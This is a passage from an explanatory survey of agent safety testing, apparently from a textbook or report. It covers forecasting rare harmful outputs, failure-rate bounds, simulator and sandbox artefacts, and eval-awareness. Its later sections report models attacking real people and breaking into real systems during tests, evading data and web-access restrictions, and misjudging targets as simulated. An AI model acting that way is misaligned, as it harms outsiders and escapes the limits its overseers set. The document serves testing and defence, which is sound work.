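| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To limit computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating any text.

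The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. The baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

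The method did better at forecasting how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability when no prompt in the test set had exceeded it. Its forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the baseline's were off by a factor in the thousands.

In a smaller experiment, the team measured elicitation probabilities by generating 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checking for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would exceed 50% in three of four cases. This method is closer to what an agent tester would need, because an agent's failure usually depends on many tool calls and can't be calculated from the probability of one answer. But running 1,000 tests 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, ten times the whole budget in the earlier procedure. Since only the ten highest scores matter, Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by dropping tests that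 clearly won't be among them.

They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a model that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, so the forecasts can prevent large mistakes but hardly help when the options are close.

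All of these tests drew the small and large sets from the same source, whereas in deployment users change what they ask and attackers adapt to the model. The tests also extrapolated by at most about a thousandfold, far short of what is needed to reach the billions of requests a popular model receives. Williams and colleagues' later work avoids extrapolation and deals with changes in use by using recent conversations, but it can't forecast anything too rare to appear in them.

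### When no run has failed

If n random runs produce no failures, a tester can apply the 3/p rule of thumb for random testing in reverse and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 runs, the limit is about 0.1%.

At T-MAP's prices, 3,000 runs would cost $30 to $120, which is cheap for a result of this kind. But an agent that handles a million tasks a day could still fail at up to 1,000 of them without contradicting the result.

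The runs must also be a random sample of real use. Repeating one test 3,000 times only gives an upper limit on the failure rate for that test, and 3,000 variations on 30 templates provide much less information than 3,000 unrelated tasks. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, the upper limit rises to about 0.125%. A guided search that finds nothing in 3,000 runs is reassuring, but no formula converts that result into a failure rate in deployment.

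After some failures have appeared, a tester can estimate how many types are still missing. Biologists have the same problem when they count species, and rely on the ones they have seen only once or twice. Suppose random testing has produced 40 failures of 12 types, of which six types occurred once and three occurred twice. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

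types seen once / failures = 6 / 40 = 15%

The *Chao1 estimator* gives a rough minimum for the number of types not yet seen:

(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 36 / 6 = 6

So at least 18 types probably exist, and the tester has found at most two thirds of them. If each type found had appeared at least five times, both estimates would suggest that few remained to be found.

Both formulas assume that failures occur independently, so they don't apply to the output of a genetic algorithm. Such a search produces many near-copies of each failure, so few types occur only once and the list looks more complete than it is. A tester should instead use failures from random runs, such as a pilot, or from logs. A tester who splits one cause into several types will overestimate how many types remain to be found.

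### Failures that belong to the simulator

All these estimates describe the test environment, and the real world may differ from it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* gives an example in which the same lane-keeping software drove the same 70-metre road, with three bends, in three simulators. The software stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

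The study's method, MultiSim, runs each test in two simulators during the search. It favours tests whose fitness scores are bad in both simulators and close to each other. A failure counts as *valid* if it also occurs in the other simulators. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% when the search used one simulator. An earlier method, which searches separately in two simulators and merges the results, reached 65%.

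More than half of the failures from an ordinary single-simulator search didn't carry over to the other simulators. That is a strong reason to recheck failures elsewhere before investigating their causes. Running every test twice uses more of the budget, so the team added a model that predicts when the simulators will disagree and skips those tests. With the model, the search found as many valid failures on average and found the first one sooner.

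Agreement between simulators is still only indirect evidence that a failure is real. A failure that appears in just one simulator may be real if that simulator is the most realistic, and requiring agreement would discard it. SimFusion's fast simulators missed most of the failures that its slow ones found, so requiring agreement would have removed good results. Simulators can also share an unrealistic assumption, like the perfect GPS signal in GARL's tests, so physical checks like the ones Liang and colleagues made with a real drone remain valuable.

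### What a sandbox leaves out

An agent's sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs during a test, can produce failures that would not occur in deployment and miss others that would. A simulated bank might complete every transfer at once, allowing the agent to pay November's bill twice. A real bank might prevent the second payment by asking for confirmation. But it might also respond so slowly that the agent assumes the first payment has failed and sends it again, a failure that a test with the simulated bank could not reveal because its transfers are immediate.

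Agent testers could adapt MultiSim's check by rerunning important failures in a second sandbox with independently written tools. No study covered here has tried this, but Williams and colleagues' 21-fold error suggests that the tools are worth checking for differences.

### Agents that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the newest models often suspect they are being tested. The usual worry is that tests therefore understate the risk.

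By contrast, a recent OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that all six models made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The study looked at what agents did when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for.

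Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose improved them substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. An agent that thinks a test rewards persistence might, for example, bypass a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work. Testers should therefore check what the agent thought the test was for, as well as whether it noticed that it was being tested.

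A tester still can't dismiss a failure just because the agent believed it was in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test at AISI in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had no part in the task. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

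The two studies are compatible if we distinguish whether an agent can fail in a particular way from how often it does. If an agent fails a test that it has misread, the failure still shows what the agent is capable of doing, though it may be a poor guide to how often the same failure happens in real use.

### Tests that reached the real world

Connecting a sandbox to the internet is an obvious way to make it realistic, but several tests that did so affected outsiders. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards included with Anthropic's generally released models were switched off.

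Other cases were accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from other kinds of work, and found no further case as severe. Nine in 43 and four in 481 million are both rates of serious misbehaviour in tests, and they differ so much largely because their denominators include different runs.

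Routine testing also had less severe side effects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

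This risk is greater for a guided search than for a fixed set of tests, because if one test leads the agent to harm a real website, the next generation may contain ten such tests. The misconfigured tests showed that instructions describing a simulation do not prevent this harm. The network has to block outside connections, and someone has to check that the block works.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring of runs, and reviewed how it designs its tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Simulated tools and copies of websites are safer than live ones, but they reintroduce the errors that made Williams and colleagues' worst forecast so inaccurate. A tester who accepts this loss of realism can still find failures, but should be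 more cautious about stating how often they occur.

### When the model changes

Even an accurate failure rate can soon become outdated. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the real rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A new system prompt or tool can presumably have similar effects without any change to the model.

Rerunning saved failures is a cheap way to check an update. Repeating 100 of them five times each takes 500 runs, or $5 to $20 at T-MAP's prices, and five repeats will usually reveal a failure that still occurs in half of its runs. Any failure that recurs needs fixing again. It is harder to interpret a failure that has stopped, because the developers may have trained the agent on those same tests, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. A team can guard against this by keeping some confirmed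 failures out of the training data and using only those to judge whether a fix has worked.
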